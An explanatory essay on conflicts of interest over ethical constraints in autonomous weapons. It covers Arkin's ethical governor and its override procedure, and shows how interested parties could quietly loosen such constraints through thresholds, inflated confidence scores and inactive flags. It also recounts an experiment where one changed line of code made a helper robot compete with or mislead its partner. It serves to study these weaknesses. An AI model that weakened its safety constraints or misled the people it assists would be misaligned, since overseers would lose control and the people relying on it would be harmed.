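# Conflicts of interest over the ethical constraints built into autonomous weapons

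## Who builds, buys and uses autonomous weapons, and what constraints they carry

AeroVironment (2026), an American maker of drones and laser weapons, says its lasers run automatic checks when a soldier presses the button to fire. These include whether the beam points away from protected "keep-out" zones and whether the laser has a proper lock on its target. If any check fails, the laser does not fire.

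Most of those checks guard against accidents, but the same arrangement can also protect the people a weapon might be used against. A constraint is a limit on what a weapon or robot will do, or on what its owner may use it for. Some constraints prevent harm that the machine's users want it to do. The people able to weaken such a constraint often gain by doing so, and the civilians it protects usually have no part in the decision.

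An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a person first switches the weapon on, and its sensors then measure things such as heat, shape, movement or radar signals. When the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, the weapon strikes. The person who activated it does not choose, and probably will not know, exactly what it will hit, or where or when.

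Even a weapon as crude as a landmine meets the definition. So do some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area and dive on a target when they find one, and the automatic guns that protect ships from incoming missiles. The definition excludes missiles that steer themselves to a target chosen by a human, software that only recommends targets, and the AeroVironment laser, which fires only when a person presses the button. Both groups include systems with constraints.

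Governments have not agreed on the wording of a definition of autonomous weapons. The *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the UN expert group on these weapons (the GGE on LAWS), covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The group dropped the word "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December, according to Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026).

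Many countries build autonomous weapons or weapons close to them. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, David Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, lists loitering munitions from Israel, China, Russia, Iran and the United States, but acknowledges that only some of the systems on his list are autonomous by definition. Apart from landmines, armed forces have so far used the truly autonomous ones narrowly. The ICRC found that they mostly use them against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and that a human supervisor can nearly always intervene. It also sees these limits weakening as militaries invest in swarms and in weapons for a wider range of targets.

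### Where a constraint sits

A constraint can sit in software, in hardware, in a contract or in a procedure, and the place largely decides who can change it.

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is constrained by software. It searches an area for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives at a match. If the radar stops emitting, the Harpy breaks off its attack. The designer (the company or laboratory that makes the system) writes the library and the code and can change both. The user often can too. For example, the American CROWS, a gun mount that a soldier operates remotely, has programmable no-fire zones, according to Air Mobility Command, a branch of the US Air Force. Software can be changed quickly, on purpose or by mistake. Nallur (2020) observed in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* that a small change in one laboratory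 robot's code, even a typing error, could completely reverse its ethical priorities. The ethical governor that the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed, a component that checks each lethal action and blocks forbidden ones, would also be software.

Hardware constraints take more effort to remove. AeroVironment lists interlock switches among its laser's checks, and defeating a physical switch requires access to the weapon, tools and some skill. The designer can leave the switch out of the next model, and a field workshop can sometimes bypass it.

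A constraint written into a contract is a promise. A supplier's usage policy sets out what customers may do with its product, and both supplier and buyer must agree to any change. The buyer is the ministry or armed service that sets requirements, pays and accepts delivery. It can press for new terms or decline to renew. A contract term cannot by itself prevent a prohibited use, and a supplier that cannot see how the customer uses the product may never learn of a breach.

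Procedures are orders, checklists and habits of supervision. They might confine the weapon to a set area, limit its activation to an hour, or require barriers to keep civilians out. The commander (the officer or official who orders the weapon's use and answers for the result) can usually change a procedure by issuing another order.

### Distinction, proportionality and rules of engagement

Protective constraints are mostly meant to implement two rules from the laws of war. These laws, also called international humanitarian law, protect civilians and limit how force is used.

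The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to attack only fighters and military objects. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and fighters who are wounded or surrendering are also protected. An object is military if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would, in the circumstances at the time, offer a definite military advantage. A warship nearly always meets this test, but a civilian lorry meets it only while carrying troops, and it looks the same to a sensor the next day when the troops are gone. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature and ban those that target people.

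The philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* gives examples of how much context a machine needs to follow the rule. It must tell a rifle from a folded umbrella, a soldier lying in ambush from one who is badly wounded, and a tank in combat from an old one that children are climbing on in a playground. Sensors and image recognition have improved a great deal since Sparrow wrote it, which makes objects such as umbrellas easier to identify. The improvement helps less with wounded soldiers, because their legal status depends on facts that a camera may not capture.

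Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. There is no fixed ratio between the two. The advantage of destroying a radar depends on what else is happening in the war that day, and the harm depends on who is nearby when the weapon strikes. In the Lieber Institute article, Sari reports wide agreement that current systems can't make such judgments.

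So designers and commanders use substitutes, such as a zone on a map, a list of permitted target types, a time limit, or a cap on the number of strikes. A substitute may allow an attack that the law forbids, or it may produce a false refusal, blocking an action that was lawful and wanted. Sari considers a weapon that breaks off whenever it cannot make the legal judgment required. It would have to disengage even when only civilian property was at risk, although many such attacks are lawful. He accepts that this design is the least technically demanding but makes the weapon less useful. False refusals are a real problem, and they are the best argument for weakening a constraint.

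Forces also follow rules of engagement, which are orders on when and how they may shoot in a given mission. A headquarters can make these rules stricter than the law, for example by forbidding fire near a border, but it cannot use them to permit what the law forbids. US policy, which Deptula quotes, requires those who authorise or operate autonomous weapons to follow these rules as well as the law of war, treaties and weapon safety rules. Because the orders change from mission to mission, a limit fixed permanently at the factory will sometimes be wrong, so armies have a sound reason to ask for adjustable constraints. However, a unit can also set an adjustable constraint looser than it should be.

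### What each party wants

Designers want sales and low liability. Advertising a weapon as autonomous can attract customers, while saying that an operator controls it can shift blame away from the designer, so a designer's description is poor evidence of what a weapon will do. In March 2021 a UN panel appeared to report that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM, to attack without human control. STM replied that the operator fully performs the weapon's missions, but a post on the Red Cross's law blog pointed out that the company had earlier advertised it as autonomous (ICRC, 2023). This doesn't prove that anyone weakened a constraint in the Kargu-2. Designers can also fairly argue that soldiers' lives depend on their products and that a weapon that refuses too often is a bad weapon. Safety can attract customers too, which is presumably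 why AeroVironment writes about it.

The operator, the person or unit that uses the system, wants to survive and to have a weapon that works. An instructor with a US Air Force security squadron told Air Mobility Command that the CROWS was "really going to save lives", meaning those of the crew, who can shoot from under cover. Some constraints serve the operator's aims. Task & Purpose, a military news site, described a rifle sight that holds back the round until its computer has calculated a certain hit. Riflemen have little reason to remove it, because it saves ammunition and kills the intended target. But a no-fire zone around a building can endanger the operator when someone inside is shooting. The operator bears the whole risk if the weapon wrongly refuses to fire, and so understandably wants the zone removed.

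Commanders want results, which increasingly means speed. According to Drone Wars UK's *Drone footage shows ‘manifestly unlawful’ US strike on civilians*, General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the British Army, said that with a new targeting network, steps that used to take hours or even days now take seconds or minutes. Human checks take time, but Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* concludes that armed forces may have to design autonomous systems to run at human speed so that a person can still intervene. Sparrow adds other pressures towards autonomy: an enemy can jam or destroy the radio links that remote control needs, air combat can turn on decisions made in seconds, and human crews are expensive.

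Commanders have a duty to protect their own troops. Deptula argues that faster targeting ends wars sooner, with fewer dead on both sides, and that a country which restricts its own forces may lose to one that does not. By his own account, he also once met a legal constraint by changing his method. When he commanded the force that patrolled the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, the Iraqi military placed air-defence weapons close to legally protected sites. An explosive bomb would have been unlawful, so he ordered the use of inert bombs, which destroy by impact alone. His further claim, that autonomous weapons cannot be indiscriminate because they select their targets, is much weaker, since a machine can select the wrong target.

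The buyer has good reason to want a weapon on time, since delay leaves soldiers with older equipment and public money is at stake. But the buyer also decides how safe the weapon must be. An old edition of the US Department of Defense's system-safety standard, *MIL-STD-882D*, left that judgment to the side waiting for the weapon by requiring contractors to reduce the risk of accidents to an acceptable level "as defined by the system user or customer". The standard covered accidents, not unlawful attacks, and a designated authority had to accept any remaining risk.

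Civilians near an attack bear the harm when a constraint fails, and they have no part in buying, testing or commanding the weapon. A treaty is one way for outsiders to protect them, but a UN weapons conference in Geneva ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate one on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to US and Russian opposition. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of uncertain legal status. The general laws of war still apply, but for most autonomous weapons no treaty specifies which constraints a designer must build in.

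### Conflict of interest and honest disagreement

A person has a conflict of interest when they are responsible for keeping a constraint but would gain from weakening it. Having one doesn't imply bad character, and many people in that position behave well. Honest disagreement about what the law requires is also common, but it is a separate matter.

The ICRC notes that Belgium, Cameroon and France, among others, read a white flag as surrender, while Canada, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States read it as a request to talk. A programmer who wants a weapon to recognise surrender has to choose between these readings, even if everyone involved is acting in good faith.

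The ICRC and Sari also disagree about who may make the legal judgments. The ICRC holds that humans must make them, and since an autonomous weapon picks its target after activation, the user must be satisfied beforehand that every possible strike will be lawful. That is feasible only under tight limits on targets, area and time. Sari replies in the Lieber Institute article that the law requires an attacker to verify the particular thing under attack. A user who knows that rocket launchers are lawful targets still has to establish whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van, and at activation there is no object yet to check. On this view, the machine must therefore do some of the verifying. The two positions differ on whether matching sensor data to a profile is a technical task or already part of a legal determination. Sari seems right that the two are hard to separate,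 though this does not make the ICRC's limits any less useful. Both views require constraints on the weapon, but Sari's relies more on those in the software and the ICRC's more on those that people set before launch.

People can also sincerely hold a legal view that serves their interests. Ten states, among them Britain, France and Germany, have declared that a commander should weigh military advantage against the attack "as a whole" rather than strike by strike. If a drone destroys one radar as part of an assault on an entire air-defence system, counting the radar's share in the larger success increases the advantage, so more civilian harm may count as proportionate. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that truly belong together, provided that the attack has definite limits. A commander under pressure has a reason to set those limits broadly. One useful test is whether the commander would defend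 the same reading if the enemy relied on it.

### Six ways a constraint fails

Imagine a weapon that should carry a no-fire zone around a hospital. The protection can fail in six ways.

| Failure | What happens to the no-fire zone | Who can usually bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| Never built | The buyer does not ask for the function, or the designer leaves it out | Buyer, designer |
| Removed | Someone deletes the function or strips out the part that carries it | Designer, or a skilled user |
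| Switched off | The function stays in the weapon but a unit disables it | Operator, commander |
| Loosened | The zone stays active but shrinks from 500 metres to 50 | Whoever controls the settings |
| Overridden | The zone stays as it was, but an authorised person permits one shot into it | Commander, or an operator with authority |
| Avoided | The buyer leaves a supplier that insists on the zone for one that does not | Buyer |

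An override is an authorised human action that sets a constraint aside in a particular case. It can be lawful. For example, a hospital may lose its protection, after a warning, if soldiers are firing from it. Loosening a constraint can also be proper, for instance if someone drew a no-strike zone too wide. A well-kept log will show who overrode a constraint and when, but if nobody built the constraint, an investigator will find no log entry and perhaps no record of a decision to leave it out.

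## Arkin's ethical governor and the operator's override

Ronald Arkin and his students at the Georgia Institute of Technology tried to write the laws of war into a weapon's software, along with a procedure for overriding them. The US Army Research Office funded the project. According to the Communications of the ACM news article *Ethical Robots*, Arkin proposed the project in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years, far less than any of his earlier Department of Defense grants. The team spent the first year surveying soldiers, roboticists and policymakers, the second designing the system and the third building a prototype.

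Arkin's case for the project rests on the record of human soldiers, who sometimes kill civilians out of fear or anger. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) argue that because a robot has no need to protect itself, it should value civilian lives above its own survival, which few soldiers could manage. They admit that nobody can guarantee a real weapon would have this feature. The buyer has a reason to leave it out, because the buyer pays for every robot lost while it waits to be sure of a target.

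### How the governor works

Arkin named the ethical governor after the mechanical governor that kept James Watt's steam engines running at a safe speed. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes the governor as a "bolt-on" component between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out.

When the control software proposes to fire at a group of people, the governor first turns sensor readings, mission data and outside intelligence into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (the area where the mission allows firing) or "the target is close to a medical facility". The statement that the robot has identified the target counts as true only if the certainty of the identification exceeds a threshold that someone set before the mission. Below that threshold, the robot may not fire,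 but it can move to get a better view.

Next, the governor checks the forbidding constraints, which encode prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If any constraint applies, the governor blocks the shot, reports to the operator which constraint blocked it and lets the planning software search for an alternative. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot reclassifies the person as a noncombatant and calls friendly forces to take them prisoner.

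The governor blocks even a shot that breaks no prohibition unless it finds an obligating constraint, which is an instruction in the rules of engagement such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". The robot is therefore never supposed to fire merely because the law allows it.

Finally, the governor searches the available weapons, aiming patterns and release positions for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and their property. This step follows the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which holds that an attacker who foresees civilian deaths must actively try to reduce them, even if they are unintended. If every option would do too much harm relative to the target's importance, the governor blocks the shot. Otherwise it releases the weapon.

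In logical terms, the governor permits a shot only if

I and (not F) and O and P

where I means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty, F that at least one active prohibition applies, O that at least one active obligation applies, and P that the search found a proportionate way to attack. A single failure blocks the shot, which makes the rule strict. But all four values depend on things that people built or typed in.

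Each constraint has its own record. This is the one that protects cultural landmarks, with the full description paraphrased:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | No attacks on cultural property, including buildings for religion, art and science |
| Activity | Active |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

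The software evaluates the bottom row and blocks the shot if it is true, which happens when the robot has identified a target and the target is near a cultural landmark. Somebody has to decide how near is too near and which places count as landmarks. The descriptions are for people to read. The "activity" entry, or active flag, determines whether the governor uses the record. The governor ignores an inactive constraint for the whole mission, although the record stays in the database.

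The software stores the laws of war, which seldom change, in long-term memory, and the rules of engagement for the current mission in short-term memory. Any change to the long-term memory requires two-key permission.

Arkin's team tried the governor in computer simulations. In one, a drone finds enemy fighters at a funeral inside a kill zone. The team had set the control software to attack every enemy it identified, so it proposes to fire, but the governor classifies the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocks the shot. The scenario is loosely based on a 2006 case in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral, so the governor's output matched the human decision.

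In another simulation, an enemy convoy stands between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor finds a position from which the drone can drop a guided bomb without damaging either building. It permits the attack, although the people in the taxi may die.

### Where an interested party can loosen it

Someone who wants to fire can do so through the governor's own settings, without breaking it or rewriting the robot's goals as a later laboratory experiment did.

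Clearing a constraint's active flag is the most direct way to override it. Armies need to be able to adjust constraints, but clearing the flag switches one off entirely. If the constraint is a prohibition from the laws of war, clearing its flag should count as a change to the long-term memory and so require two keys. The design has no equivalent lock for mission rules, such as an order not to fire outside the kill zone. It relies on the person who writes such a rule to accept responsibility for it.

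Whoever writes the mission rules has a good deal of power, because they draw the kill zones and write the obligations. The governor needs only one obligation to apply, so a broadly worded one can justify almost any shot that no prohibition blocks. In most armed forces, the person writing these rules would work for the commander. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that "great responsibility" falls on those who write the rules and those who translate them into code, and that badly worded rules of engagement have often contributed to unlawful or needless deaths among human soldiers.

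The proportionality search also depends on the target's military necessity, a number that a human assigns. The prototype used a scale from one to five, with made-up limits for each level. At level one the governor allowed no collateral damage, at level two a low amount, at levels three and four a medium amount, and at level five a high amount. The convoy in the simulation had a rating of two. With a rating of one, the governor would have forbidden the attack that endangered the people in the taxi. A separate prohibition would have protected the hospital at any rating.

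### A worked example of the certainty threshold

Arkin's design also lets whoever prepares the mission choose the certainty threshold. The figures that follow are illustrative and do not come from his design.

Let p be the probability that a target is a fighter, B the value of hitting a fighter and C the cost of hitting a civilian. A shot gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. On average, firing pays when pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

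p > C/(B + C)

Someone who thinks hitting a civilian is 19 times as bad as hitting a fighter is good (C = 19B) will set the threshold at 19/20, or 0.95, while someone who thinks it is only three times as bad (C = 3B) will set it at 3/4, or 0.75.

Suppose the weapon meets 100 possible targets, each with a 0.8 probability of being a fighter. With a firing threshold of 0.95, it fires at none of them, which spares an expected 20 civilians and lets an expected 80 fighters go. With a threshold of 0.75, it fires at all of them and hits an expected 80 fighters and 20 civilians.

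Each choice is consistent with the values behind it. If C = 3B, the 100 shots are worth 80B − 60B, a gain of 20B. If C = 19B, they are worth 80B − 380B, a loss of 300B. The laws of war don't set a percentage. The 80 fighters who got away may attack the operator and commander's unit the next day, while the harm C falls on civilians. After a week of refusals, even a commander who cares about civilians may come to think that 0.95 was too cautious.

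Lowering the threshold means changing one number. All 20 mistaken shots would then pass the governor's checks, because the software had classed each victim as a fighter. The proportionality search wouldn't stop them either, since it counts harm to bystanders but not to the supposed target.

The designer of the recognition software can produce the same result less visibly. If the software reports a certainty of 0.96 when it is right only 80 per cent of the time, all 100 shots will pass a threshold of 0.95. An inspector who read the settings would find nothing wrong. To discover the problem, the inspector would need data on how often the software had been right in realistic conditions.

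Arkin's team planned for mistakes discovered after the robot has fired. A component called the ethical adaptor keeps a running total that the team calls guilt. The total rises when operators or friendly troops criticise the robot's actions, or when the damage from a shot is worse than the governor had estimated. As it grows, the robot loses the use of its most destructive weapons first, and at the maximum it cannot fire at all until people have reviewed its actions after the mission. In one simulation, a robot helicopter drops a guided bomb with an estimate of no civilian casualties, and ground forces then find that it killed two noncombatants.

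According to Arkin and colleagues, each harmful event adds a(β − θ) to this brake's total, where β measures the harm, θ is a threshold fixed for the robot at the start of the mission, and a is a factor between 0 and 1 that becomes smaller as the mission becomes more important. The simulation set this factor to 0.75. If a commander declared the mission vital and it fell to 0.25, the same harm would add only a third as much. The designer or the commander also sets the maximum total. Operators may be able to lift the ban on firing if they accept responsibility and submit to an outside review.

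### The responsibility advisor and the two keys

Arkin's team designed a second program, the responsibility advisor, to establish who has accepted responsibility for what. Before a mission, the operator enters their name, military ID number and the date of their latest training, and a server checks them. The operator then picks a mission from a list that a commander has approved. The program displays the mission's obligations one at a time, with news stories about similar cases and the law that applied to them, and the operator must acknowledge each obligation. It also displays any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator accepts responsibility for the mission by typing their name.

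The advisor also handles overrides. An override reverses the governor's decision, whichever way it went:

| Governor's decision | Does the operator override it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | The weapon cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | The weapon can fire, against the governor's decision |
| Permission to fire | No | The weapon can fire |
| Permission to fire | Yes | The weapon cannot fire |

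The operator can stop a shot at once from the console with a single key, without explaining why beforehand. Permitting a forbidden shot takes two keys, which are coded authorisations from two different people. The program lists each constraint the shot would violate and explains why, and the operator must tick each one off. Once the override goes through, the system logs it and notifies legal counsel in the US military and "International Authorities", which the design does not name. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that he hoped the message to military lawyers would discourage illegal attacks.

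It makes sense for stopping to be easier than firing, because a unit can often attack a missed target later but nobody can take back a shot. The choice of key holders is harder to defend. Arkin and colleagues write that the two would ideally be the operator and the operator's immediate superior. Requiring two keys protects against one person acting in anger or by mistake, but much less against a motive both people share. These two want the same mission to succeed and may have comrades under the same fire, and the superior may even have ordered the attack. A military lawyer outside the chain of command would have less to gain, although waiting for one would take time the unit may not have.

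The notice reaches people outside the unit, but only after the override has taken effect, and it deters nobody unless they act on it. Notifying international authorities would also require an armed force to report its own possible war crimes within moments. A buyer who objected could have that notification left out of the finished weapon.

The team justified the override with Walzer's view that a leader may break the laws of war only in the face of an "imminent catastrophe". The software checks who turned the keys and whether the operator acknowledged the constraints, but not whether a catastrophe is imminent, so two people who wanted to hit an ordinary target could use the same procedure.

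Arkin and his co-authors generally advise against using the override, and write that "it may be wise to omit it entirely from the design", since the weapon could then err only by not firing. Omitting it would remove one way to fire a forbidden shot, but would also leave operators no way to correct a mistaken refusal. Units that couldn't override the governor might instead lower the certainty threshold or broaden the obligations, neither of which triggers a message to a lawyer. If units can still change those settings, a well-recorded override may be safer than none.

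### What the tests covered

In a feasibility test, the team checked whether the advisor showed users all the obligations and prohibitions of a mission. An experimenter posing as a naive user tried to carry out two missions based on real events. One was the Taliban funeral. The other came from a video of an American Apache helicopter firing on three insurgents planting a bomb. Two died, and the pilot was then told to kill the third, who was wounded. In both cases the advisor displayed the relevant rules.

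The screens worked, at least for a user with no reason to ignore them. The experimenter had no comrades in danger and no superior waiting for results. A soldier who has clicked through the same warnings fifty times may stop reading them, which this kind of test can't detect. Nobody tried to defeat the system, either. The helicopter case is particularly hard for the design because the pilot was following an instruction. A reminder of the law would have helped only if the pilot had been willing to refuse, and whoever gave the instruction might well have held the second key.

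The team had begun further experiments on whether people who used the advisor followed the law more closely than people who didn't. They tested the governor only in simulation and assumed that the robot could already tell fighters from civilians. The team chose many of the numbers arbitrarily and described the work as a proof of concept.

### Arkin and his critics

Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, argued that a "fundamental clash of interests" makes the comparison with a steam engine misleading. The owner of a steam engine is glad to have a governor, since an engine that runs too fast may destroy itself, but the operator of an armed robot may want to take the shot that the governor blocks. Matthias concluded that this clash makes effective control impossible in the form Arkin proposed. "Impossible" is probably too strong, because many soldiers follow rules they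 could evade, and the keys and notices make evasion harder. But the central weakness, as the objection shows, is that everyone able to change the settings may gain from a looser governor.

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics, describes a care home owner who saves money by turning down the heating, which gives elderly residents hypothermia. The law then forces the owner to install a thermostat permanently set to a safe temperature. Sharkey argues that the thermostat itself is not ethical, and that Arkin's "guilt" is just a number that switches off the weapons, much as a thermostat cuts off the heat. The thermostat still protects the residents because outsiders imposed it and the owner can't change the setting. Arkin's governor lacks these safeguards, and adding them could be one solution to the conflict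 of interest.

Sharkey's main objections were technical. The governor is a "back-end system" that has no sensors of its own and depends on software that others must build to tell a wounded soldier from a baby. Sharkey also distinguished two problems of proportionality. The easy one is choosing the weapon that does the least harm. Near a school with 200 children, good software might reduce the number killed from 200 to 50. The hard one is deciding whether to attack at all, which requires a judgment about what the attack would achieve.

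Much of this criticism is right. Arkin's search solves the easy problem but leaves the hard one to the human who rates the target's necessity, often long before anyone knows who will be nearby. Sharkey went too far, though, in writing that the governor has no inference engine, because the prototype applies logical rules to its evidence.

Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that accurate target recognition was beyond the state of the art in most situations, but expect machines to surpass humans eventually through faster processing, more types of sensor and data from many viewpoints. In an interview published as *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (Weng, 2017), Arkin said that software could not capture all the laws of war, and that autonomous weapons should have only narrow uses, such as clearing a building or countering snipers. He would restrict them to high-intensity wars between states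 and keep them out of counter-insurgency.

Sparrow thinks Arkin badly underestimates how hard it is to tell lawful from unlawful targets, though he agrees that narrow uses make this much easier. The reply is good as long as the use stays narrow, but that limit is a procedure, and the commander would have to follow it even when a wider use looked attractive.

Newer AI has made some people more optimistic. In Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*, a commentator who has grown more optimistic since 2014 now thinks it should be possible to train an AI to act ethically, using the existing laws of war. Arkin's team, by contrast, avoided machine learning in the ethical components because people can read and correct an explicit rule. An outsider would find it harder to see whether someone had loosened a constraint in a trained model.

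The philosopher Peter Asaro doubts that the law of war is suitable for programming at all. In passages quoted in *Just say "no!" to lethal autonomous robotic weapons* (Fleischman, 2015), he calls the rules of war "a hodge-podge of laws, rules, heuristics, and principles" that mostly require people to think about what they are doing and do not dictate a particular action. Arkin answers that a robot does not have to work out moral principles for itself, but only to apply those that humans have already agreed on in international conventions. This answer works better for a prohibition on attacking hospitals than for proportionality, where the agreed principle still leaves most of the decision open.

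Asaro also argues that a human must determine the legality of lethal force "in each and every case". The responsibility advisor does not meet this standard, because its operator approves target types and areas before the mission and the robot later applies them to particular people. The ICRC and Sari disagree about whether anyone can judge a strike lawful before the weapon has found its target. Advance approval is easier to defend for a radar station in an empty desert than for a person on a street.

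Sparrow argued in an earlier article that fully autonomous weapons are unethical because, if one committed a war crime, nobody could fairly be blamed for it. Arkin and colleagues reply that the problem is solvable if everyone involved explicitly accepts responsibility at each step, and that armed forces already use weapons with some autonomy.

An operator's signature makes it easier to find someone to blame, but the blame may be unfair, because the operator may have no means of knowing that the weapon's recognition software is overconfident. The designer would then benefit from the signature. Arkin's team also wants developers and the people who write the rules to accept responsibility, and an investigation would need their records as much as the operator's.

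Sparrow has a further objection that would hold even if the software worked. Arkin holds that using robots is ethical if they distinguish fighters from civilians better than human soldiers typically do. Sparrow replies that this assumes only consequences matter. In his view, letting a machine select people to kill fails to respect their humanity, although he accepts that what counts as respect is partly a matter of convention. A reader who thinks the number of civilian deaths should decide the question will side with Arkin if robots do perform better. Whether they do depends on the particular weapon and where it is used, and simulations cannot establish it.

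In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) imagine an engineer, possibly malicious, who delivers software for a railway switch. A robot must detain her if the software could ever send a train into a group of workers, and otherwise release her. The robot can read all the code, but no program can make the right choice for every piece of software she might deliver. Such a program could solve the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops, and Alan Turing's work showed that no general method can do this.

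The example is contrived, as the article says, and it does little to undermine a governor that can refuse to fire whenever it is unsure. It matters more to weapons inspectors, because no general procedure can determine, for every program a ministry might buy, whether it contains a forbidden behaviour. Engineers can still prove such things about particular programs, especially small ones designed to be verified, which is a reason to keep a governor simple.

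William Fleischman, a computer scientist, goes furthest, calling the governor an "ethical smoke-screen" that makes the development of autonomous weapons look legitimate and urging engineers to refuse to work on it. He also argues that robots make it easier to go to war, so a weapon that saves lives in each battle could lead to more battles and more deaths overall. He suggests that the research may ease the consciences of people who take military money.

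He offers little evidence about motives, and $300,000 is a small sum for an army that wanted to buy a good reputation. He has a stronger case about how the idea is used in debate. He quotes the philosopher John Sullins, who wrote that if Arkin's governor succeeded, it would be immoral not to deploy robots equipped with it. A constraint that nobody has built can therefore already serve as an argument for the weapon. Arkin's general defence is that the alternative is also bad. He writes that humanity has a dismal record on the battlefield and that "simply being human is the weakest point in the kill chain".

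No armed force is known to have fielded Arkin's governor or anything as comprehensive. Arkin told Weng that the project ended around 2010 and that the team never intended to field the system, though he hoped others would use its core ideas. He had earlier told Communications of the ACM that researchers who hand in such a project "get little or no feedback" from the Defense Department. Other researchers have since proposed simpler governors that check only for protected objects. Arkin's team adapted the design for a health-care robot that steps in when a patient with Parkinson's disease and a carer start shouting at each other.

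## An experiment that made a helpful robot harmful

Nobody tried to defeat Arkin's governor, but Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield, then both at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, later tampered with an ethical robot of their own as an experiment. Their paper *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) describes how changing a single line of code turned a robot that helped its partner into one that competed with it or misled it. Vanderelst, who had since moved to the University of Cincinnati, presented a revised version (2018) with a gloomier conclusion at a conference in New Orleans.

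The paper begins with a shell game, a street swindle in which a player bets on which cup hides a ball. The player has a robot assistant, Walter, whose X-ray vision can find the ball. Walter points to the right cup and stops the player from choosing a wrong one. To do this, its software must predict what the player will do with and without help, and include the fact that the player doesn't want to lose money.

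### How the robots played

Vanderelst and Winfield built a version of this game with two Nao robots, 60 cm tall humanoids. One stood in for the human player and the other was the assistant. Two spots in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena served as buttons, and a robot pressed one by walking onto it. In each trial one button was correct, and only the assistant's software had this information. The experimenters picked which button the player set off towards. A correct press counted as a reward and a wrong one as a penalty.

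Four overhead cameras tracked both robots, which a desktop computer controlled over WiFi. The assistant therefore never had to recognise anything for itself, and recognition is the hardest part of a weapon's job.

About once a second, the assistant's software evaluated five actions: do nothing, walk to the left or right button, or point to the left or right button. For each action, it predicted where both robots would end up. It inferred the player's goal from its direction of travel. It assumed that the robots would stop if their paths came within half a metre of each other, and that the player would go wherever the assistant pointed.

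The software then scored each predicted outcome by the distance d, in metres, between a robot's final position and the wrong button:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

A robot standing on the wrong button scores 0.08. The score rises to 0.5 at a distance of 25 cm and 0.92 at 50 cm, and is above 0.999 at one metre. Call the player's score H and the assistant's own score A. The line of code that Vanderelst and Winfield changed combines these into a total, q:

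- Helpful robot: q = H, so only the player's outcome counts.
- Competitive robot: q = A, so only the assistant's outcome counts.
- Aggressive robot: q = −H, so the worse the player does, the higher the total.

The assistant carries out the action with the highest q, provided that the highest and lowest values differ by more than 0.2.

### One trial under three settings

As an illustration, suppose the two buttons are two metres apart and the assistant stands midway between them. The left button is correct, but the player sets off towards the right one. If the assistant walks to the right button, it gets there first and the player stops half a metre short.

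| Assistant's action | Helpful (q = H) | Competitive (q = A) | Aggressive (q = −H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.08 | 0.999 | −0.08 |
| Walk to the left button | 0.08 | 1.000 | −0.08 |
| Walk to the right button | 0.92 | 0.08 | −0.92 |
| Point to the left button | 1.000 | 0.999 | −1.000 |
| Point to the right button | 0.08 | 0.999 | −0.08 |

The helpful assistant points left, and the player changes course and wins. Blocking the right-hand button is the second-best option, because it keeps the player off the wrong button but doesn't direct the player to the correct one.

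The competitive assistant walks to the left button and takes the reward, while the player carries on and loses. The margin is tiny because the formula measures distance from the wrong button, so standing a metre from that button earns almost the maximum score.

Three actions tie at −0.08 for the aggressive assistant, and all three let the player go on to lose. In the laboratory, the assistant did nothing. If the player had instead set off towards the correct button, doing nothing would have scored −1.000 and pointing to the wrong button −0.08, so the assistant would have pointed to the wrong button.

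The real robots behaved this way too. When the player started towards the correct button, the helpful assistant left it alone, the competitive one went to the same button and blocked the player's path, and the aggressive one directed the player to the wrong button, so the player lost. The paper shows the robots' paths in 18 trials, three for each combination of setting and starting direction. These are enough to show that the change works, but too few to measure a failure rate.

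The trials are weaker evidence about harm to people, because the player was a robot that always followed the assistant's pointing. A person who lost twice after taking the assistant's advice would probably start to ignore it.

### Why the same abilities help and harm

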